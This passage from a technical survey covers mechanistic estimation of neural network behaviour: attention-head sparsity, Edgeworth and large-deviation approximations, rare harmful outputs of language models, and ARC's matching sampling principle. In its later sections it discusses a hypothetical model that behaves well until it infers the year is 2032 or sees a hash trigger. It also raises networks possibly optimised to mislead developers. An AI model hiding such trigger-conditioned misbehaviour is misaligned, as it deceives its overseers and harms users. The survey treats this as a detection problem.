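Individual heads differ widely from these averages. At a context of 64,000 tokens, *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found one head that needed only 21 tokens to cover 90 percent of its attention and another that needed 24,621. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026) counted the tokens needed to reach a given share of the attention in each of the 160 full-attention heads of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This number generally grew more slowly than the context, but the rate varied widely between heads. Heads therefore approach the diffuse limit only slowly as the context grows.

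The effect of depth is less clear. *SemShareKV* (2025) found that attention averaged over a layer's heads concentrates on fewer tokens in deeper layers, in all three models it tested. But in Mistral-7B, Oskin found that sinks took 84 percent of the attention weight in layer 2 and only 35 to 39 percent in layers 0 and 13. Some differences between layers may therefore come from sinks rather than from how selectively heads attend to other tokens.

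None of these studies reports the share of heads that fall between the limits. The typical entropies suggest it is large, perhaps a majority, but an average entropy cannot establish this. Oskin sorted heads by the kind of token they read, such as the previous token or distant content words. Only one of the 1,024 heads attended almost entirely to one kind, and 1,005 spread their attention over several. Most heads therefore mix several jobs, but a head that does so could still read a single token each time.

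A head can also move from one limit towards the other. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) describes "rigid" heads, whose entropy stays near zero, and "dynamic" heads, whose entropy changes from one token to the next. In Mistral-7B, the median head put at least 90 percent of its weight on sinks for 3.8 percent of tokens. A quarter of heads did so for more than 22.6 percent of tokens, and another quarter for fewer than 0.4 percent. A head's general role seems more stable, since *Full Attention Strikes Back* found that the heads good at retrieving distant information were much the same across documents.

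### Treating the two cases together

For a single input with known scores, we can combine the two limits by computing the sinks and the highest-scoring tokens exactly and estimating the average of the rest. If the remaining tokens have 10 percent of the weight and their values have a correlation of 0.2, replacing those values with their known mean gives an error of about 4.5 percent of a single value's fluctuation. The error stays small even when correlations are strong because the averaged tokens have little total weight.

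Software for running long contexts already uses this idea. *vAttention* (Gonzalez and Stoica, 2025) keeps the top tokens and randomly samples the rest, guaranteeing that the error stays below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. It matched the quality of full attention using as little as a twentieth of the tokens. *Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval* (2026) adapts the sample size to each query, so a diffuse head can get a larger sample than a sharp one. A fixed rule would do worse because, as *SpargeAttention2* (2026) points out, a fixed number of tokens is too few for a diffuse head, while a fixed share of the weight may capture little more than the sink.

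Each of these guarantees holds for only one text, and the software has to run the network on that text to get the values. A mechanistic estimate would require deducing from the weights how often each head is sharp, diffuse or switched off, and what it reads in each case. It would also have to account for which heads change state together, because the next layer receives the sum of their outputs. With three states for each of the 32 heads in a layer of Mistral-7B, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations. The estimate would therefore require either assuming that heads switch nearly independently or showing that only a few of these combinations are common.

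## Does a small average error say anything about rare behaviour?

A small average error guarantees very little about rare behaviour, because it can still be far larger than the probability we want to estimate. Corrections to a Gaussian also grow quickly in the tails, so an expansion that works well for typical inputs can fail for unusual ones. Even so, estimates of rare events in random networks have been much more accurate than the bounds guarantee.

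Rare events matter for safety because people send language models so many queries. At a million queries a day, a harmful answer with a one-in-a-million chance per query occurs about once a day. The Alignment Research Center adds that ordinary training may never sample a rare dangerous event, in which case the network never learns to avoid it.

### Corrections grow in the tails

Take a quantity with mean 0, variance 1 and a small third cumulant γ, also called its skewness. The first term of the Edgeworth expansion multiplies the Gaussian density at z by

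1 + (γ/6)(z³ − 3z).

The sum of 1,600 independent exponential variables, rescaled to unit variance, has γ = 0.05. We can compare the corrected density with its true density, both expressed as multiples of the Gaussian density.

| Standard deviations from the mean, z | Corrected density | True density |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 2.30 |
| 7 | 3.7 | 10.7 |
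| 10 | 9.1 | 900 |

The correction is under 2 percent at one standard deviation from the mean and about 92 percent at five. The effective parameter therefore grows roughly as γz³, so it can be large far from the mean even when γ is small. The corrected density is negative below about −5.1 standard deviations. This has little effect on an ordinary average, because the sum lands more than five standard deviations from its mean less than once in a million draws.

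Adding terms improves accuracy in the tail only slowly. For a sum of independent variables, γ shrinks as 1/√n, so going twice as far into the tail with the same relative correction requires 64 times as many terms. In a wide random network, the third and fourth cumulants of a neuron both shrink as 1/n. The fourth-order correction grows as z⁴, so going twice as far requires about 16 times the width.

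### Absolute and relative error

If p̂ is an estimate of a probability p, its absolute error is |p̂ − p| and its relative error is |p̂ − p|/p. The bounds in earlier sections limit the absolute error. For the sum of 1,600 variables, the Berry–Esseen bound is about 0.03, while the chance of exceeding the mean by five standard deviations is 0.00000074, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound even though its relative error is 100%.

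The bound for cumulant propagation has the same weakness. With width 256 and cumulants up to order K = 3, the typical error is of order 1/4,096, ignoring constants. Using the bound to guarantee a relative error below 30 percent for an event with a two-in-a-million chance would take K = 6.

If a behaviour occurs with probability p, estimating p from N sampled inputs gives a relative error of about 1/√(Np). To estimate a one-in-a-million chance to within 10 percent, we need to see the behaviour about 100 times, which takes about 100 million runs. Once p falls below 1/N, the typical relative error exceeds 100 percent, which is worse than always guessing zero.

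The way we score errors also affects which method looks best. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁷ and two methods estimate 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. Both are wrong by a factor of ten, but the first has 100 times the squared error. For safety, the second mistake is usually worse. The Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. It gives 1.4 for the overestimate and 6.7 for the underestimate, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero.

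### Rare events in random networks

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events in random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. The first three layers used ReLUs. The last used a threshold function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They used K = 3 and compared the method with sampling that used similar compute, enough for N = 5,695 runs.

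Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30 percent at probabilities 100 times below 1/N, or about two in a million. Plain sampling would have a relative error of about 1,000 percent there. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below 1/N. At even lower probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

The Edgeworth example does not imply that the method should have failed sooner. For a Gaussian, two in a million corresponds to about 4.6 standard deviations. The skewness correction in the example is already 70 percent there, but a third-order method includes that correction, and the corrected density is only 10 percent too low.

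The comparisons in the experiment support this explanation. Wu and colleagues also estimated the mean and variance of each input to the threshold from samples, then assumed the input was Gaussian. This did about as well as cumulant propagation restricted to means and variances, so most of the error came from leaving out the higher cumulants. Estimating the third cumulant from samples too helped, but less than propagating it, and one likely reason is sampling noise. With 5,695 samples, an estimate of the skewness is typically off by √(6/N), or 0.03, which changes the density at 4.6 standard deviations by about 45 percent.

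The absolute error was also far below the general bound of 1/4,096. Every term of the Edgeworth expansion contains the Gaussian density, so a mistake in a cumulant affects the absolute error less and less as the threshold moves outwards. No theorem yet uses this to bound the relative error for these networks.

### What large-deviation theory offers

Large-deviation theory estimates how fast the probability of a rare event shrinks, without starting from a Gaussian. For the average of n independent copies of X, Cramér's theorem states that the chance of exceeding a value x above the mean is roughly e^(−nI(x)), where

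I(x) = the maximum over λ of λx − log E[e^(λX)].

For exponential variables with mean 1, I(x) = x − 1 − ln x, while the Gaussian approximation replaces it with (x − 1)²/2. We again average 1,600 variables and ask how often the result exceeds 1.125, five standard deviations above the mean.

| Method | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Gaussian with the skewness correction | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
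| e^(−nI) alone | 97 × 10⁻⁷ |
| e^(−nI) with its leading prefactor | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| True value | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The exponential alone is 13 times too large, but it is an upper bound at every n, known as the Chernoff bound. This is useful for safety because the bound never underestimates the probability. The theory also works where the Gaussian fails. For the chance that the average exceeds 1.5, the Gaussian estimate is too small by a factor of about 10²¹, and this factor grows with n.

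Applying this to a trained network is difficult. The function log E[e^(λX)] contains all the cumulants of X, and keeping only the first few again gives an approximation that may fail in the tail. The theorem also requires independent terms. With the shared variable C from the first section, the chance that the average exceeds twice its mean tends to about 5 percent as n grows, instead of shrinking exponentially.

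Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues proved a large-deviation principle for wide random MLPs, including those with ReLUs, in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (2026). The probability in their theorem is over random draws of the weights, not over inputs to a given network. They describe large deviations during training as a largely open problem.

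### Rare outputs of small transformers

Gabriel Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied trained transformers with one, two and four layers. (Wilson Wu led the later work on random MLPs.) They drew each input token independently and estimated how often a chosen token would be the network's top prediction. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each estimation method had enough compute for roughly 100,000 runs.

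Two of their methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then reweights the results to correct for the change. One method raised the probability of tokens that seemed likely to produce the target. The other started from a random input and repeatedly replaced tokens, using gradients to choose promising replacements.

The best method based on the network's internals was quadratic logit decomposition. It collects activations from the final layer and rescales them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated. It then splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, and combines each of these parts with every remainder. With 100,000 activations this gives 10 billion combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method did worse than the two importance-sampling methods but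 better than plain sampling and a simple Gaussian fit.

That ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, partly because an estimate of zero would have had an infinite loss. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it returned zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated, most strongly for the rarest tokens, because it presumes that the two parts of an activation are independent when they are only uncorrelated.

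Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of 10⁻⁹, for example, is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, each of which takes few samples to estimate. The method moves through activation space, using gradients to stay near typical activations while it raises the target token's score step by step. When they scored over- and underestimates equally, it did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition had the lower loss because of its upward bias.

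Parulekar and Liu's method still needs a model of how activations are distributed. In a typical tuning comparison, a Gaussian had about five times the loss of a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution. This is direct evidence that Gaussian tails are a poor starting point even in small trained transformers. The typical error ranged from a factor of about 4 for the best target token to over 1,000 for the worst, and they stress that their estimates are not certified bounds.

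### Larger models and other kinds of rarity

Researchers have since estimated rare events in full-size chat models, though by sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) fixed the prompt and estimated how often a model's random choice of words leads to a harmful answer. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the results to correct for this. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴, which the same number of ordinary samples would usually miss.

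They also showed that testing a single answer per prompt can be misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6 percent of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent of the requests. Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

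In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt instead. They used a second language model to help define a distribution of prompts, then estimated how often a model's answers become extremely long or repetitive. Their method needs only the answers, so they could also test answer length in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates changed substantially with the choice of second model, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

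*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment by fitting the extreme values among the test queries. This requires the test queries to be representative of those in deployment. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues consider the field to be at an early stage.

### When an adversary chooses the inputs

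A change in the distribution of inputs can make a rare event common. If no input becomes more than r times as likely as before, the event becomes at most r times as likely. A true probability of 10⁻⁹ therefore stays at or below 10⁻⁴ for r up to 100,000. But any uncertainty in our estimate is also multiplied by r, so an absolute error of 1/4,096 leaves no guarantee once r reaches 4,096.

An adversary can make r much larger by choosing one particular input. If we draw 100 tokens independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, each text has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, so r can be as large as 10⁴⁷⁰. With r that large, no realistic bound on the average error usefully limits the error on the chosen input. The average number of gate errors in an earlier section has the same limitation, because it doesn't show which inputs cause them.

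The danger can also come from the network itself. In a talk, *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton described a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies. In the hardest case, the model changes its behaviour only when a cryptographic hash of the input is a long string of zeros. Testers have no efficient way to find such an input, even though the model can easily compute the hash.

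Hilton proposes searching for a distribution that contains the trigger instead of a specific input that sets off the misbehaviour. Testers who do not know who will be president in 2032 could randomise the name and other details so that a few of the articles would be convincing enough to set it off. An estimator that uses the weights might then identify three neurons that each detect one detail, and find that the model misbehaves when all three are active. It could estimate the chance of this without producing a convincing article.

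This replaces a worst-case problem with an average over a broader distribution. But the probability being estimated may then be extremely small, so the estimator needs good relative accuracy, and it also has to find the relevant neurons. Hilton expects that the estimator may need advice pointing out a hidden trigger, because nobody can be sure of finding one efficiently from the weights alone.

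## What can be trusted when no parameter is small?

Without a small parameter, nobody can yet guarantee the accuracy of a mechanistic estimate for a trained network of useful size. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore aims for a weaker standard, that an estimate should be no worse than sampling with the same compute. It has met this standard for several random problems and for trained networks with up to 32 parameters. Others try to recover a small parameter by changing what they expand, or measure the error instead of bounding it.

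### No worse than sampling

ARC calls its standard the matching sampling principle and conjectures that it holds for every kind of network. Let M(c, x) be the output of a network with parameters θ, where x is a random input and c is a second input called the context. The task is to estimate the average over x for a given c. For every θ there should be an explanation π, a string at most a constant factor longer than θ, with which an estimator G can meet two conditions at every tolerance ε:

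- G runs in time of order Time(M)/ε², where Time(M) is the time for one run of the network.
- On average over random contexts, its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output:

E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]].

Sampling 1/ε² inputs already meets both conditions, so the principle also requires G to be mechanistic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by one of its researchers, gives the working rule that an estimator must never assume unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a simple calculation predicts an average output of 0, but we try 100 of the 1,024 possible inputs and the network outputs 1 on each. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the inputs it has checked and estimate 100/1,024, or about 0.1. If the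 network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation for this, and the estimator needs that explanation to get the right answer.

The contexts prevent a trivial solution in which π just contains the average output. A 50-bit context gives about 10¹⁵ different averages, too many to list in an explanation the size of a trillion-parameter network, so π has to describe something about the network that helps with most of them. ARC does not require accuracy on every context, because a context could encode a complicated program that an explanation written in advance cannot cover.

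This standard is weaker than requiring a small error. If there is time for only 100 runs, it allows a typical error of a tenth of the output's standard deviation. ARC asks for no more because some behaviour may have no explanation. Suppose that only ten input bits matter and that the network assigns 0 or 1 to their 1,024 combinations as if by coin flips. The estimator must then check combinations one by one. If it has time for 512 and assumes that the rest average one half, it improves only modestly on sampling, with about a quarter of the squared error.

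The standard is still useful because it requires no assumptions about the weights and anyone can test it on a network small enough to sample thoroughly. ARC also expects that a method able to match sampling everywhere would do far better on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones.

For rare events, however, the standard is very easy to meet. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a combination lock, where always guessing that the probability of opening it is zero is already very accurate in absolute terms. If an event has probability p, the squared error of guessing zero is p², while the standard allows an error of about p/N when the estimator uses as much compute as N runs. If p is one in a million, guessing zero therefore meets the standard for any N up to a million. An estimator could meet the standard and still be useless for the events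 that matter most for safety, so ARC's hopes depend on the extra accuracy it expects in structured networks, which the principle does not guarantee.

### Where estimates have matched sampling

ARC has met the standard, or nearly met it, for averages of random products

F(c₁, x) F(c₂, x) … F(cₖ, x),

in which the cᵢ are random and known. One such average is the chance that a random point lies on the positive side of k random planes. Another gives the number of solutions to a random logical formula, a problem known as #3-SAT. The method multiplies in one factor at a time. After each step it simplifies the running product, keeping the part that is likely to matter most once the remaining factors come in. It needs no explanation string, because random factors have no structure to point out. The Alignment Research Center reports that its methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic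 factors, on all these problems except one. The exception is the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones, a relative of the determinant in which every term has a plus sign.

The case of two planes shows why the method can work so well. Let v₁ and v₂ be unit vectors perpendicular to the planes, with inner product ρ, and let x be a standard Gaussian vector. The best linear approximation to the function that is 1 when v·x is positive and 0 otherwise is

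1/2 + (v·x)/√(2π).

Multiplying the approximations for the two planes and averaging gives 1/4 + ρ/(2π), while the true value is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). At ρ = 0.1 they differ by 0.00003, and sampling would need more than 200 million draws to be as accurate. The standard doesn't require a small parameter, but this success depends on ρ being small, and ρ is small here only because random directions in n dimensions have a typical inner product of 1/√n.

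Trained networks are much harder. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied most take a sequence of random numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Sequence length | Accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | much more efficient |
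| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly as efficient |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | no competitive estimate yet |

For the smallest model, ARC divided the plane of possible inputs into six regions in which the network is linear. In two of these regions, the network weights its two inputs equally to within one part in 2¹¹. The line where its answer changes is therefore tilted slightly from the correct line. The angle between them gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the same approach fails for larger models.

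In the 432-parameter model, ARC found that five of the 16 neurons approximately compute maxima of the inputs read so far, with some leaving one input out. ARC did not track the errors in these descriptions, which are more serious for the more complicated neurons. Most of the other 11 neurons are too densely connected to describe this way. ARC would regard a method that matched sampling on this model as a major breakthrough.

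### Splitting the weights into structure and randomness

In the first section, a shared variable C made the Gaussian estimate for a sum of n exponential variables inaccurate, however large n was. If we know about C, we can apply the Gaussian approximation at each fixed value of C, where the remaining terms are independent, and then average over C with a one-dimensional integral. At n = 100 this gives 0.36972, while the true value is 0.36974. Once we treat the shared part exactly, 1/n is a small parameter again.

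Wu and colleagues similarly suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part. Training selected the structured part to lower the loss, and they would apply an expansion only to the random part. They take the idea from Terence Tao's account of how mathematicians study the prime numbers.

A small experiment of theirs also indicates why the present methods need this. Cumulant propagation gives a differentiable estimate, so they used it to train a width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 network, without running either on sampled inputs. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One explanation they offer is that the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

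We were told what C was in the sum, but in a network someone has to find nearly all of the structured part. A leftover correlation of one part in ten thousand, if it has the same sign throughout, is enough to spoil an estimate in a layer of 10,000 neurons.

### Updating the explanation during training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to find the structure while training creates it, and compares this plan to a proof by induction. The results for random networks are the base case, since every network starts from random weights. For the inductive step, an explanation string, which ARC also calls advice, would record which higher-order terms the estimator should track, and a second program would update the string at each gradient step.

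A layer of 10,000 neurons has 10⁸ incoming weights but about 1.7 × 10¹¹ third-order cumulants. An explanation as long as the weights could list at most 0.06 percent of these cumulants, so the plan works only if training makes few of them important, or makes many important in a pattern that has a short description. The updates must also be very accurate. If each of a million steps adds an error of one millionth in the same direction, the total error is 1, whereas independent errors would total about 0.001.

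ARC's version of the principle for trained networks allows the second program about as much time as training, which would roughly double the total computation. Cryptography provides a reason to watch the training run instead of analysing the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If weights can hide structure this way, no efficient analysis of the weights alone will find it.

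The estimator would have to use the explanation without verifying it. ARC accepts this because its guarantee is an average over the random choices in training, so the second program has to produce good explanations on average. If the estimator had to work without unverifiable claims, ARC's formulation would multiply its allowed running time by the number of parameters, which would be far too slow for a large model.

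In the compression version of the plan, the explanation describes a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. The intuition is that any structure strong enough to mislead an estimator should also allow a shorter description of the weights. If so, one could compress the weights until only randomness remained, then apply a method designed for random networks to the result.

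The description must also be fast to use. AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human examples, has a very short complete description: the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But recovering the weights from this description means repeating the training run. ARC's researcher speculates that the right explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

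ARC has found a counterexample to the simplest form of this idea. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Suppose a network applies such a function to its own weights and then behaves according to the result. The result could be highly structured while the weights look completely random. A short description of the result would not give a fast way to reconstruct the weights, because that would require inverting the function. The estimator then needs a compressed description of the result, and nobody has a general rule for which intermediate quantities to compress.

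David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, raises a different problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). A model has to memorise some facts, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and an explanation of the model has to include these as assumptions. But an explanation that also assumes "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to" explains nothing about whether the model is deceptive. Matolcsi saw no way to decide how much of an explanation to devote to each fact.

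Paul Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan no longer requires this decision. The explanation should describe everything the model has learned, using about as many numbers as the model has parameters. The estimator should handle unstructured details by computing for longer. Only simple facts about the data would remain unexplained. In a chess program, for instance, the estimator should estimate how much losing the queen lowers the chance of winning more accurately than playing games with the same amount of computation would.

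This makes the plan easier to test, but so far there is no example of it working. The 2026 account acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) estimates a less than 50 percent chance that finding explanations is tractable, and about a 10 percent chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

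### Measuring the error instead of bounding it

If we cannot bound an estimate's error, we can try to measure it. One check is to compute the next term of the expansion. If that term is large, the estimate is unreliable, as it was for the product of three inputs in an earlier section.

A small next term is weak evidence that an approximation is accurate. Take a pre-activation that equals √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Its third, fourth and fifth cumulants are all zero, so the next three corrections to the Gaussian approximation vanish. Yet the Gaussian estimate of its average after a ReLU is 0.399, while the true average is 0.289. The first nonzero cumulant after the variance is the sixth, which is −6. In a controlled expansion, a theorem bounding all the remaining terms rules out such hidden errors.

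The other check is to compare the estimate with samples, which takes little effort. A hundred runs are usually enough to reveal an error of more than about 0.2 standard deviations of the output. To learn how well a method works in general, we also need to test it on many networks, because an estimate for one network can be right by luck. ARC suggests adding random noise to a model's weights and averaging the squared error over the noisy copies. But the noise may blur the fine structure that makes the original model difficult, which would make the method look better than it is. Retraining from different random seeds would be a better test but would take more compute.

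If a behaviour never appears in N independent tests, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its probability is below about 3/N, but only for the distribution we tested. Hilton gives the example of a model that misbehaves once it infers that the year is 2032. This model would pass any number of tests on text from earlier years, so the estimate could be right for that text even though the model is dangerous.

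In number theory, a pattern can hold throughout a large range and then fail. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every N above 1, at least half of the numbers up to N have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The conjecture holds for every N up to 906,150,256 and fails at 906,150,257.

### Looking for variables that interact weakly

Renormalisation is a method from physics that repeatedly replaces variables with coarser ones and tracks how the interactions between them change. If the interactions become weak, their strength can serve as the small parameter, even though it was not small at first.

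The one-dimensional chain of spins is the simplest example. Let K be the strength of the interaction between neighbours divided by the temperature. If we sum over the possible states of every second spin, the remaining spins form another chain with a new strength K′, where

tanh K′ = tanh² K.

If K starts at 1, four repetitions reduce it to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and finally 0.01. We can then treat the remaining spins, one in 16 of the originals, as nearly independent. This gives the right answer for the chain, which mean-field theory gets wrong.

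On a square grid, the same step creates new interactions between more distant spins and among groups of four. After a few steps there are too many interactions to track, and keeping only some of them is an uncontrolled approximation. At the temperature where magnetism appears, the interactions do not become weak.

Dmitry and Lauren belong to Principles of Intelligence, a group with a research programme on renormalisation for neural networks. They argue that a real network would be very hard to split into a simple background and small parts that respond to it, and that renormalisation may supply the tools. This is still a plan. Their clover-leaf experiment and the theory of modular addition both use mean-field methods, and no result from 2025 or 2026 appears to have found coarse variables whose interactions measurably weaken in a trained transformer.

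There is no obvious way to choose such variables. In a magnet, nearby spins affect each other most, so grouping them makes sense. The neurons in a layer have no comparable distance between them, because each can connect to every neuron in the next layer. Someone would first have to find a grouping, then show that it reduces the interactions on inputs other than those used to find it.

### How physicists came to trust approximations without bounds

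Physicists often rely on approximations whose error nobody can bound. Near the temperature at which a material becomes magnetic, its response to a weak magnetic field grows as an inverse power, γ, of the distance from that temperature. Mean-field theory gives γ = 1. Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher used renormalisation to calculate corrections in powers of ε = 4 − d, where d is the number of dimensions. For an ordinary three-dimensional magnet, ε is 1, which is not small. Yet adding the first correction gives 1.167 and adding the second gives 1.244, close to the true value of 1.237. The third moves the result away to 1.195, as expected from a divergent series.

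Physicists trust the calculation because very different methods give nearly the same exponent. These include computer simulations, other kinds of series, and measurements on fluids, whose critical points should follow the same laws. If the expansion were wrong, all of these methods would have to be wrong by about the same amount, for unrelated reasons.

Density functional theory, a standard method for calculating the properties of molecules and solids, approximates one part of the electrons' energy with a formula that has no general error bound. Chemists trust it because they have compared its predictions with experiments and more accurate calculations for thousands of substances, and know roughly how large its errors tend to be and where it fails. For example, standard versions largely miss the weak attraction between distant molecules and predict that some insulating oxides conduct electricity.

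Mathematicians sometimes prove a heuristic's prediction later. A simple heuristic for Pólya's problem treats whether a number has an even or odd number of prime factors as a fair coin flip. Mathematicians have since proved that the two kinds of number are equally common in the long run.

A neural network differs from these cases because gradient descent has optimised its weights to do well on its developers' tests, and possibly to mislead the developers. Nothing has optimised a molecule's electrons to agree with an approximation on the substances chemists check. The Alignment Research Center is therefore willing to use samples to learn about the data, such as how often people ask for help with homework, but not to predict the network's behaviour from samples alone.
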